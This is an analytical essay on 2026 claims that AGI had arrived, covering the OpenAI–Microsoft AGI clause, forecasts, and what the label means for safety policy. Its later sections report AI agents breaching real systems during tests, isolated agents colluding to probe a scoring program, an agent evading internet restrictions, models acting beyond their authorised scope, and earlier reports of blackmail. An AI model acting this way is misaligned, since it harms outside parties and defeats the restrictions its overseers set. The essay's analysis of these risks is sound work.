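Huang made his second announcement on 6 September, when he posted on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it, after deleting an earlier version of the post that put the number at 300,000. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that he didn't mention the billion-dollar company this time. He did promise 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

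Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Its growth depends on AI companies continuing to believe that more chips will give them better models. TechSpot (2026) remarks that Huang sounded on both occasions as if he was trying to sell chips. That motive is a good reason to look for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false. Huang's post contained very little evidence.

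### "I do think we're there"

Brockman spoke more carefully. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters at Astra's launch on 3 September, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In the Stratechery interview, given before the launch, he wasn't sure which model counted as AGI, and thought it might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Fortune (2026) reports that he once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces.

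OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When reporters asked Brockman whether the company was declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's charter, however, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the company has also defined it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. AGI Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

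A few months earlier, according to R&D World, Brockman had said that AI was "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI and that he expected AGI within a couple of years. He said its abilities would still be uneven, but even the weakest would be good enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

By that standard, Astra probably falls short. Business Standard reports that the model scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate work with many steps. These tasks may be harder than ordinary office work, and we would need to see how people score on them. Still, a model that could do "almost any" task would probably score higher than 41.4 per cent.

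Brockman co-founded OpenAI, which sells Astra, and he was speaking at Astra's launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Altman has sometimes used the term as marketing himself. In January 2025, Kahn reports, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and around the same time he told an interviewer that the term had become "very sloppy".

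The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital also announced that AGI had arrived, in a January 2026 essay called *2026: This is AGI*. Its "functional definition" of AGI is the ability to figure things out. That is a reasonable description of something useful, but it sets no level of difficulty, so a crow that works out how to open a box would meet it. Sequoia has invested in OpenAI and profits if other people share its enthusiasm. The essay is evidence of what an investor believes, or wants founders to believe, but it contains no new experimental evidence.

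### Marcus, Walsh and others reply

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks for a bet and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Roytburg mentions three: writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. She presents these as things a well-educated adult can do. Most people could laugh at the right moments and perhaps master the game, but very few well-educated adults could write the screenplay.

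Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write the definition based on ten abilities, then switched to tasks that in several cases look more like superintelligence. The complaint seems fair about the screenplay. But Marcus and Brundage wrote their list of tasks before Astra existed, and we at least know from it what would count against his view. Marcus also has something to gain, since he has a bet to win and a long public record as a sceptic to defend.

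Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a single such failure would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires *every* human ability. Chen and colleagues expect failures like this and don't think they matter.

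Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that "generally smarter than humans" leaves out which humans, at which tasks, and with what tools or memory. She doesn't believe Astra has reached AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's announcement, but without a definition we also can't say that Astra has fallen short of AGI.

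The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". That weekend he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. This is an example of what benchmarks miss, though it may not apply to GPT-5.6's successor, Astra, whose main improvement was supposed to be in operating computers.

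### When AGI was a term in a contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Kahn reports that OpenAI's non-profit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore have cut off its largest investor from later technology by declaring that it had built AGI.

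OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a more measurable definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that their 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was far from that in 2025, when it reportedly took in $13 billion and burned through $8 billion in cash, according to Kahn.

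In October 2025 they changed the procedure, as Microsoft (2025) announced. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Three things depended on AGI under the new terms:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
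- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI.

Microsoft's licence to the models would run until 2032 whether or not OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft to dispute it, which explains why they wanted an outside panel.

The panel's importance didn't last. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't use the words "AGI" or "panel", and none of the terms it lists depends on either. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, conclude that the AGI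 clause is gone. Brockman confirmed in September that "AGI" no longer triggers anything in a contract.

By the time Brockman said "I do think we're there", his statement had no legal effect and no panel had to agree. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have put a large sum of money at stake, and Microsoft would have had good reason to demand proof.

### What the forecasts predict

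Forecasts of AGI usually define the term, but newspapers and social media often quote only the date. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a widely quoted survey that asked AI researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, not when AGI would arrive. Of those who answered, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

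Chen and colleagues cite this survey result as a sign of how many experts disagree with them. But the question was about whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within three years if she thought somebody would soon find a better method. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach. Developers have since relied heavily on training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and on software harnesses that store notes. Some respondents may have regarded these as current approaches and others as new ones.

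Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and see how accurate they were, has two questions with detailed criteria. Its "weakly general" AI is a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test conducted in text;
- score at least 90 per cent on a test of what pronouns refer to, which requires common sense;
- do as well as the top quarter of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
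- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

On 26 July 2026, before Astra's release, the site's forecast for this was August 2028. Models have been good at school mathematics for years, so the date may depend on the less obvious conditions. For example, a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and someone has to choose to teach a model the Atari game. A forecaster could therefore choose 2028 even if they think current models are already clever enough.

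To count as the "first general" AI on Metaculus, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send pictures and sound and try to expose it as a machine. It must also average 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. When connected to a suitable robot, it must assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. The forecast date for such a system was October 2032. That forecast is partly about robots, which Chen and colleagues consider irrelevant because they don't think general intelligence requires a body.

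The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports a median of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from people with outstanding records as forecasters. Its AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also depend on a condition, that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for that was 80 per cent. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

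0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40 per cent. Without the condition, the date by which AGI is as likely as not would be later than 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish AI research, puts the date at 2042. Its surveys ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer depends heavily on the wording. In its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked some researchers about every task and others about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks, but only by 2116 for occupations. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later. Since a change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, we can conclude little from the eight-year difference between AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research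 Institute.

| Forecast | Hardest or least usual requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Learn an Atari game in under 100 hours | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Beat human workers on cost as well as quality, at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |

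Interest rates are an indirect forecast that doesn't use the word AGI. Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres. But he told Roytburg that Astra added hardly anything to them, and he cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that long-term rates fell slightly on average around major model releases. Investors apparently don't expect growth of 10 per cent a year. They could be wrong, or they could think that Astra is as intelligent as a person but will take decades to change the economy.

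### Three dates and one set of beliefs

Suppose a pharmacist thinks today's best models are as broadly competent as an individual person, although they can't learn her job the way she did. She expects a developer to train one system in 2028 that passes all four of the "weakly general" tests. She also expects AI to surpass the best professionals in one occupation after another, but not the best psychotherapists until 2050.

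A forecaster who expects one particular future could still give three different answers about when AGI will arrive, because definitions of AGI differ. She could tell a philosopher who uses Chen and colleagues' definition that it already has, enter 2028 on Metaculus, and answer 2050 when the Forecasting Research Institute asks.

Her dates still have to be consistent with each other. If every system that meets one definition would also meet a second, she can't give the second a later date. A system that beat nine in ten professionals at every non-physical job would surely count as broadly competent by Chen and colleagues' standard, so she would contradict herself if she expected that system in 2028 but a broadly competent one only in 2050.

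People can also give the same date for AGI but mean different things by it. Her brother, for example, may say "2028" as well, but mean that AI will be doing most office work by then, so the two of them would disagree about whether she should retrain.

### Four questions to ask

Anyone who hears that AGI has arrived, or will arrive by a certain year, can ask:

1. Which definition does the speaker have in mind? Huang accepted Fridman's in March and gave none in September.
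2. Which system is it about, and with which harness? Halperin's playlists tested GPT-5.6, not Astra, and Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness.
3. Which people is the system supposed to match? Walsh mentions an eight-year-old, while Marcus's list requires someone who could win an Oscar.
4. Who checked it, and what do they gain from the answer? Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to leave this to independent experts, but Huang and Brockman were speaking for companies that profit from Astra.

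The claim "AGI has arrived" answers only part of the second question, by naming Astra. Claims that answer all four questions tend to be much narrower. For example, ARC Prize found in its own tests that Astra, with a harness that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels.

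## What the answer changes in the case for urgent safety work

News that AGI had arrived would seem to matter a great deal for AI safety, but people draw very different lessons from it:

- AGI is dangerous and it is here, so we should act now.
- AGI is here and no catastrophe has followed, so the fears were overdone.
- AGI is not here, and claiming otherwise leads people to trust AI with too much.
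- Risk depends on particular abilities, so it makes little difference what we call the system.

### Dangerous in one sense, here in another

*AGI is Here*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for alarm. Two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 in February 2026, its author tried to recall what "AGI" would have meant in 2018. The answer was a system that could think, plan, attempt most tasks a human can, and achieve goals, including instrumental goals it sets for itself. An instrumental goal serves another goal, as when a program asked to speed up a website decides that it first needs to get the server's logs.

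The author believes both models clearly think, plan and achieve goals. They can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but the author attributes that to their harnesses. The author calls the models "minimum viable AGI" and warns that "we are nowhere near ready".

The post at least uses one definition throughout. An argument that combines "AGI is here" from the Comment with "AGI is dangerous" from older writing about risk uses two. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that the most plausible existential risk from AI (a risk to humanity's whole future) would come from success in "creating agents with intelligence that surpasses our own". The AGI that Chen and colleagues describe need not be an agent or surpass anyone's intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) requires less ability than Ord does but still requires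 autonomy, defining AGI as "autonomous systems that perform most tasks as well as a human expert".

The combined argument looks like this:

1. AGI would threaten humanity.
2. AGI is here.
3. Therefore, a threat to humanity is here.

Ord supports the first premise if "AGI" means autonomous agents more intelligent than we are. Chen and colleagues support the second if it means broad and deep competence. Their claims don't support both premises under any single meaning of "AGI". Warnings about autonomous agents more intelligent than we are provide fairly weak evidence about systems that are only broadly and deeply competent. *Turing cycles* therefore raises a substantive objection when it criticizes the Comment's switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because people associate "AGI" with decades of warnings.

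If general intelligence always brought autonomy with it, the argument's first premise would hold, but its second would fail. The LLMs of early 2026 would not count as AGI, because by the Comment's own account they lacked independent goals. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) does hold that "any AGI agent will necessarily be an autonomous complex adaptive system", with its own motivation and lifelong learning, and that these attributes inevitably make dangerous behaviour possible. On this view, a universally trustworthy AGI agent is no more realistic than a universally trustworthy human being.

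Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes a milder case for the same conclusion. It advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, but says that measures to protect human safety will become necessary as we move towards systems that match or surpass human intelligence. A reader who accepts both this and the Comment would be too quick to conclude that those measures are needed now if they have only been persuaded to use a less demanding standard, because changing the standard can bring the date of AGI forward by years without making any machine more capable.

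### A year without a catastrophe

The novelist Robin Sloan announced AGI in January 2026 in a much calmer tone, writing that "Generality has been achieved, & now we can proceed to new questions" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A reader could easily conclude from this that the fears about AGI were overdone, though Sloan doesn't say so. People warned for years that AGI might be a disaster, and on his account it has arrived without one.

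This makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. Ord did not predict that broadly competent LLMs would be catastrophic, so a year with such LLMs does not test his prediction.

A year without catastrophe barely tests his view, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on one theory, there is a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year of any broadly competent system appearing. On a second, the danger comes from autonomous systems beyond human ability, and the chance with today's systems is 1 per cent. On a third, AI is harmless. The probability of a year without catastrophe is then 10 per cent on the first theory, 99 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third. One such year is strong evidence against the first theory, but it multiplies the odds of the second against the third by only 0.99.

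The reassuring argument has some support. If Chen and colleagues are right, general competence arrived in systems that mostly do nothing until asked a question, which is evidence against the claim in *Bounded Alignment* that a system can't be generally competent without having ambitions of its own. A person who expected the first broadly competent machine to have such ambitions should therefore worry somewhat less.

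Safety work is less urgent while AI systems have little autonomy, but the industry is working hard to give them more. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes companies building systems that can make decisions and achieve goals with minimal human oversight, under pressure to show a return on investments of many billions of dollars. An assistant that only answers questions leaves its user to do the work, so autonomy is a large part of what these companies are trying to sell.

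### The Oracle of Delphi

At Daily Nous, Will Conner quotes the Comment's reply to critics who say that LLMs lack agency. Chen and colleagues concede that, unlike people, present LLMs do not form independent goals or act unprompted. "But intelligence does not require autonomy", they write. They compare an LLM with the Oracle of Delphi, "understood as a system that produces accurate answers only when queried".

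According to Conner, they add that we may be tempted to confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both. They also say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence.

Conner says he would ask a student who wrote this for much more argument. If general intelligence requires forming new goals, as he finds plausible, then autonomy is a necessary condition of it. That doesn't make autonomy part of general intelligence, just as pilots need good eyesight to get a licence though eyesight isn't part of the licence. So the remark about what intelligence consists of doesn't refute the claim that general intelligence requires autonomy. The Oracle doesn't settle the dispute either, because she, like the alien on the radio, might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

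A better defence of the Comment is that an oracle can easily be turned into an agent. Suppose a program asks the Oracle, "The goal is to make the website faster. Here is everything done so far and what happened. What should I do next?" The program carries out the answer, adds the result to the record and asks again. The Oracle still speaks only when queried, but together with the program it can pursue the goal all night. A harness does roughly this with an LLM. If the same model is an oracle in a chat window and an agent inside a short loop of code, it would be strange to say that the loop supplied the general intelligence.

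That supports the Comment's argument about intelligence, but it makes the comparison much less reassuring, because anyone with access to the model can write the loop.

An oracle can do harm just by answering questions. Herodotus tells how Croesus, the king of Lydia, asked the Oracle at Delphi whether he should attack Persia. The Oracle, who never left her temple, answered accurately that he would destroy a great empire if he did. Croesus attacked and lost his own empire.

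*If AGI Is Already Here, Then This Is an Emergency of Care* (2026) argues for urgency based on this passive kind of AI. It accepts the Comment's conclusion, including the claim that LLMs have no goals of their own, and infers that all responsibility for what they do falls on the people who train, deploy and question them. It adds that people consulted the real Oracle occasionally, whereas LLMs now write search results, teaching materials, news summaries and, increasingly, the text on which later models train. The essay therefore argues that companies should slow deployment until they understand what they are teaching these systems and what the systems are teaching us.

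The essay goes too far in claiming that a system without agency cannot refuse a task, since LLMs often refuse tasks. But their developers trained them to do so, so the point about responsibility still holds. The essay's case also depends much more on the scale of deployment than on how intelligent the systems are. A mediocre chatbot that wrote half of all news summaries would raise the essay's worry far more than a brilliant one with ten users.

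Even people who think autonomy is central to the danger don't treat its absence as proof of safety. Keep The Future Human, an essay against building full AGI, classifies AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence. It proposes forbidding systems that combine all three at a high level. It would allow "passive oracles", but says that systems with two of the properties are riskier than systems with one and will take major effort to manage. It compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw is dangerous even though it won't attack anyone on its own initiative.

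Chen and colleagues seem to agree that the urgency comes from autonomy. Erika Johnson reports their view that AI systems are becoming more autonomous, which doesn't make them more intelligent but does make responsible design and shared governance an urgent priority. David Danks, one of the four, worries about systems that can "dramatically impact the world without being mediated through a human", and thinks safety should be part of the design from the beginning. Leon Bergen adds that our ignorance of how LLMs acquired their abilities matters more as those abilities grow. Johnson doesn't say who would share in the governance or what rules they would make. But the group's concern clearly starts from people giving these systems more freedom to act, not from the claim that AGI is here.

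### What agents did in 2026

In February, a Daily Nous commenter named Andrew asked whether AI systems hadn't already shown agency, given reports of models trying to change their own programming or blackmail their users. Another commenter, "Not so fast", replied that chatbots had only produced text resembling what people write, and had not, for example, ignored the user and tried to inject code into the servers they ran on.

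Recent events have weakened that reply. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR published an investigation which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

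Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. That month, an OpenAI agent in a training run also got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

These events don't refute the Oracle reply. People started every one of the tests, and nothing in the reports suggests that a model developed a goal of attacking Hugging Face independently of its task. But "autonomy" covers several kinds of behaviour with different implications for safety. A courier who has to deliver a parcel by noon exercises ordinary, useful autonomy when she chooses her own route. If she breaks through a locked gate to save time, she is still pursuing her employer's goal, but by a means nobody authorised.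 If she abandons the delivery to start a business, she has adopted a goal of her own.

According to the Comment, LLMs don't form independent goals, such as opening a bakery. But the agents of 2026 harmed outsiders by getting past restrictions, so a system doesn't need independent goals to be dangerous. It may only need a goal from someone else, enough skill to find an unauthorised way to reach it, and too little regard for the restrictions.

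Most of the breaches happened in hacking tests, where the agents had been told to break into some target, so they are weaker evidence of how an agent that books train tickets would behave. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how often models overstep more carefully, in a simulation. According to The Next Web, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to carry it out, so Astra may be more inclined to overstep, or it may just succeed more often when it does.

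### Trusting a system too much

Marcus and his co-authors warn instead that, as institutions build AI into scientific and administrative decisions, overestimating its cognitive capacities "risks misallocating trust, responsibility, and authority". They call the belief in AGI a strategic misjudgement as well as a conceptual error.

Eryk Salvaggio explains in Tech Policy Press how the label could do this. He thinks the public hears "AGI" as a claim that the machine is aware of what it knows, and so assumes that it can weigh evidence. The word "general" also suggests that the machine is good at any task, which discourages people from asking whether an LLM suits the one they have. One of his examples is a lonely person who feels consoled by a chatbot and becomes increasingly isolated. A therapist would have to judge whether the chatbot is helping, because knowing how intelligent it is wouldn't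 answer that question.

This warning identifies a real risk. Judging by the medical tests described earlier, a hospital that took GPT-5's exam score at face value would have expected better X-ray reports than it got. But people can also underestimate LLMs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have caused less trouble if they had been less competent, yet a manager who has heard that LLMs only predict the next word may see no harm in giving one the company's passwords.

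Trust also requires more than competence. A firm hiring an accountant wants to know whether she can do the books and whether she will steal, and a dishonest accountant is worse if she is brilliant. The critics' evidence, which is about exams and news ratings, mainly concerns competence. Someone could accept the Comment in full and still refuse to let an LLM approve payments, because showing that a system is intelligent doesn't show how it will behave when nobody is checking. So the warning is sound advice whether or not AGI is here, which makes it a weak argument that AGI isn't here.

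### Thresholds for particular abilities

The companies' own safety rules mostly avoid the question of general intelligence. They rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific dangerous ability that oblige the developer to add safeguards. A threshold works in roughly three steps:

1. The developer picks a kind of severe harm, such as attacks on critical computer systems, and describes what a model would have to be able to do to make it much more likely.
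2. Testers try to find out whether the model can do it. They often switch safeguards off, because they want to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or nobody can rule out that it has, the rules require protection, for example tighter security or limits on who may use the model.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is rated "High" if it could significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI rated a model High for cyber abilities for the first time, GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and, as Reuters reported, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger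 controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber abilities. It restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

None of this required deciding whether Astra was AGI. A model that could break into a hospital's network would be just as dangerous if it couldn't follow a film or remember what happened last week. A model can also cross one threshold without crossing another. Anthropic concedes in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but judges that it had not reached the threshold for *novel* weapons of those kinds.

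Thresholds also have unclear boundaries, as the word "novel" shows. But they raise smaller questions than "is it generally intelligent?", and experts in a single field can investigate them.

Thresholds have other weaknesses. The developer usually decides whether its own model has crossed one, and it can rewrite the rules. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Thresholds also cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance. And they measure a model's capabilities, although the breaches of 2026 were alarming because agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within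 its authorised scope in internal tests. A test of the model's maximum hacking ability could have missed that problem.

### A toy calculation

The claim that the label makes no difference to risk is easier to assess with numbers. All the numbers here are invented.

A company gives an AI agent 1,000 long tasks a year. It has tested the agent and believes that on any one task there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent will stray into a system it has no permission to enter. The company's safeguards fail to stop it one time in five, and each failure costs £5 million. The expected harm per year is

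1,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × £5 million = £1 million.

The company's safety manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent counts as AGI. Then she reads the Comment, finds the argument about bodies and oracles convincing, and raises this to 90 per cent. She has learned nothing new about what the agent does, so the expected harm is £1 million if it is AGI and £1 million if it isn't:

0.2 × £1 million + 0.8 × £1 million = £1 million

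0.9 × £1 million + 0.1 × £1 million = £1 million.

A month later, testers find that the agent takes unexpected steps that no one asked for on long tasks, and that it strays on 2 per cent of tasks.

| Stage | Belief that AGI is here | Chance of straying per task | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 0.1% | £1 million |
| After reading the Comment | 90% | 0.1% | £1 million |
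| After the new tests | 90% | 2% | £20 million |

The manager now has an excellent reason to spend money on safeguards, whether or not she has heard of the Comment. But the example assumes that she has already measured what matters. If she hadn't, beliefs about general intelligence could affect expected harm.

### When the label still matters

Suppose she can't run the tests. She thinks an agent with broad, flexible competence would get around her safeguards more often, so she puts the expected harm at £4 million if the agent is generally intelligent and £500,000 if it isn't. Her overall estimate is then £1.2 million if she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is generally intelligent, and £3.65 million if she thinks the chance is 90 per cent. The label affects her estimate here because it summarises abilities nobody has measured.

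This makes sense only if her belief rose because of evidence about the agent, such as seeing it solve many unfamiliar problems. If it rose because a philosopher persuaded her to stop requiring a body, the agent is as likely as before to find a way around the safeguards, and she should lower the £4 million to match her looser definition of the term. The summary is also less reliable for LLMs than for people, since an LLM's success at one kind of task is a poorer guide to its success at another.

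A commenter under *AGI is Here* thinks debating the label is a waste of time, because AGI is "a cloud of things" and what matters is which of them are here and what follows. A reply says people can disagree about exactly where AGI begins and still find the concept useful for identifying systems that can reasonably be called AGI. Both can be right, because the label's usefulness depends on the audience. A safety engineer who has the test results doesn't need it, but it might at least help a minister with little time understand that the system isn't a single-purpose program like a spam filter.

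The label can also matter when it is written into a rule. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. That promise has little force unless people can agree on what counts as "close to building AGI". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how much trouble a definition can cause once money depends on it.

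Proposals for legislation differ in how much they would leave to the courts. Keep The Future Human would treat creating or operating an AI system that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, subject to strict liability. This means that whoever causes harm has to pay for it even if they took every reasonable precaution. Because the rule includes autonomy, it fits the older arguments about risk better than the Comment's definition does. But a company facing a large claim would have a strong incentive to argue that its product was only *moderately* general, and a court would then have to decide the philosophical dispute.

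interface, a European think tank, suggests classifying agents by how autonomous they are, with standards of care for users and developers and insurance that compensates victims promptly. It needs no test for AGI. Nor does the approach of the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, it would let people harmed by AI systems sue the companies under federal law. The person whose bank account an agent has emptied would not have to prove that the agent was generally intelligent, which seems like a considerable advantage.

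Finally, the term "AGI" gets attention. TIME describes a 2024 Senate hearing at which former AI company staff warned about AGI. Senator Richard Blumenthal responded that AI at least as smart as human beings was no longer far off or science fiction but "here and now". Senator Josh Hawley said these witnesses had less reason than company executives to paint a rosy picture. A hearing about agents that stray on, say, 2 per cent of long tasks would probably have drawn less attention.

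Drawing attention to AGI can also have drawbacks, however. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, observes that governments and the biggest technology firms already base important decisions on their own ideas of what AGI will bring. A government that prepares for an autonomous superhuman agent and gets a very good chatbot may invest in the wrong protections and take the next warning less seriously. *If AGI Is Already Here, Then This Is an Emergency of Care* argues that talk of catastrophe already draws attention away from present failures. Incidents also attract attention, and they make it clearer what went wrong. Axios reported in September, for example, that Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

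### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in, whatever its rivals did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

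Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". If each generation speeds up work on the next, there is less time to check each one. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic estimates Claude now leads about a quarter of the work of building its successors, though people still supervise that work. The estimate is based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so it needs outside checking, which is one reason to want the evaluators.

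This reason for slowing down depends on one ability, doing AI research, and on how fast it is growing. A system could speed up AI research enormously without learning an office manager's job, and it would be just as good a reason to slow down. The need for outside evaluators doesn't depend on AGI either. Competing companies have an incentive to test too little and release too soon, and outsiders can't tell whether they have.

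According to press reports, OpenAI also paused work because of something its agents had done. The company went on training after Greg Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era on 3 September. Later that month it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India links the pause to the agent that got past its internet restrictions, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

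Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Zuckerberg accepts that a dangerous model should wait and disputes only whether companies need to agree on it together. Whether they do depends on whether a company will still delay a model when it expects a rival to release one first. In February, Anthropic limited its promise to pause to cases where it has a significant lead, which suggests that it doubts a company would.
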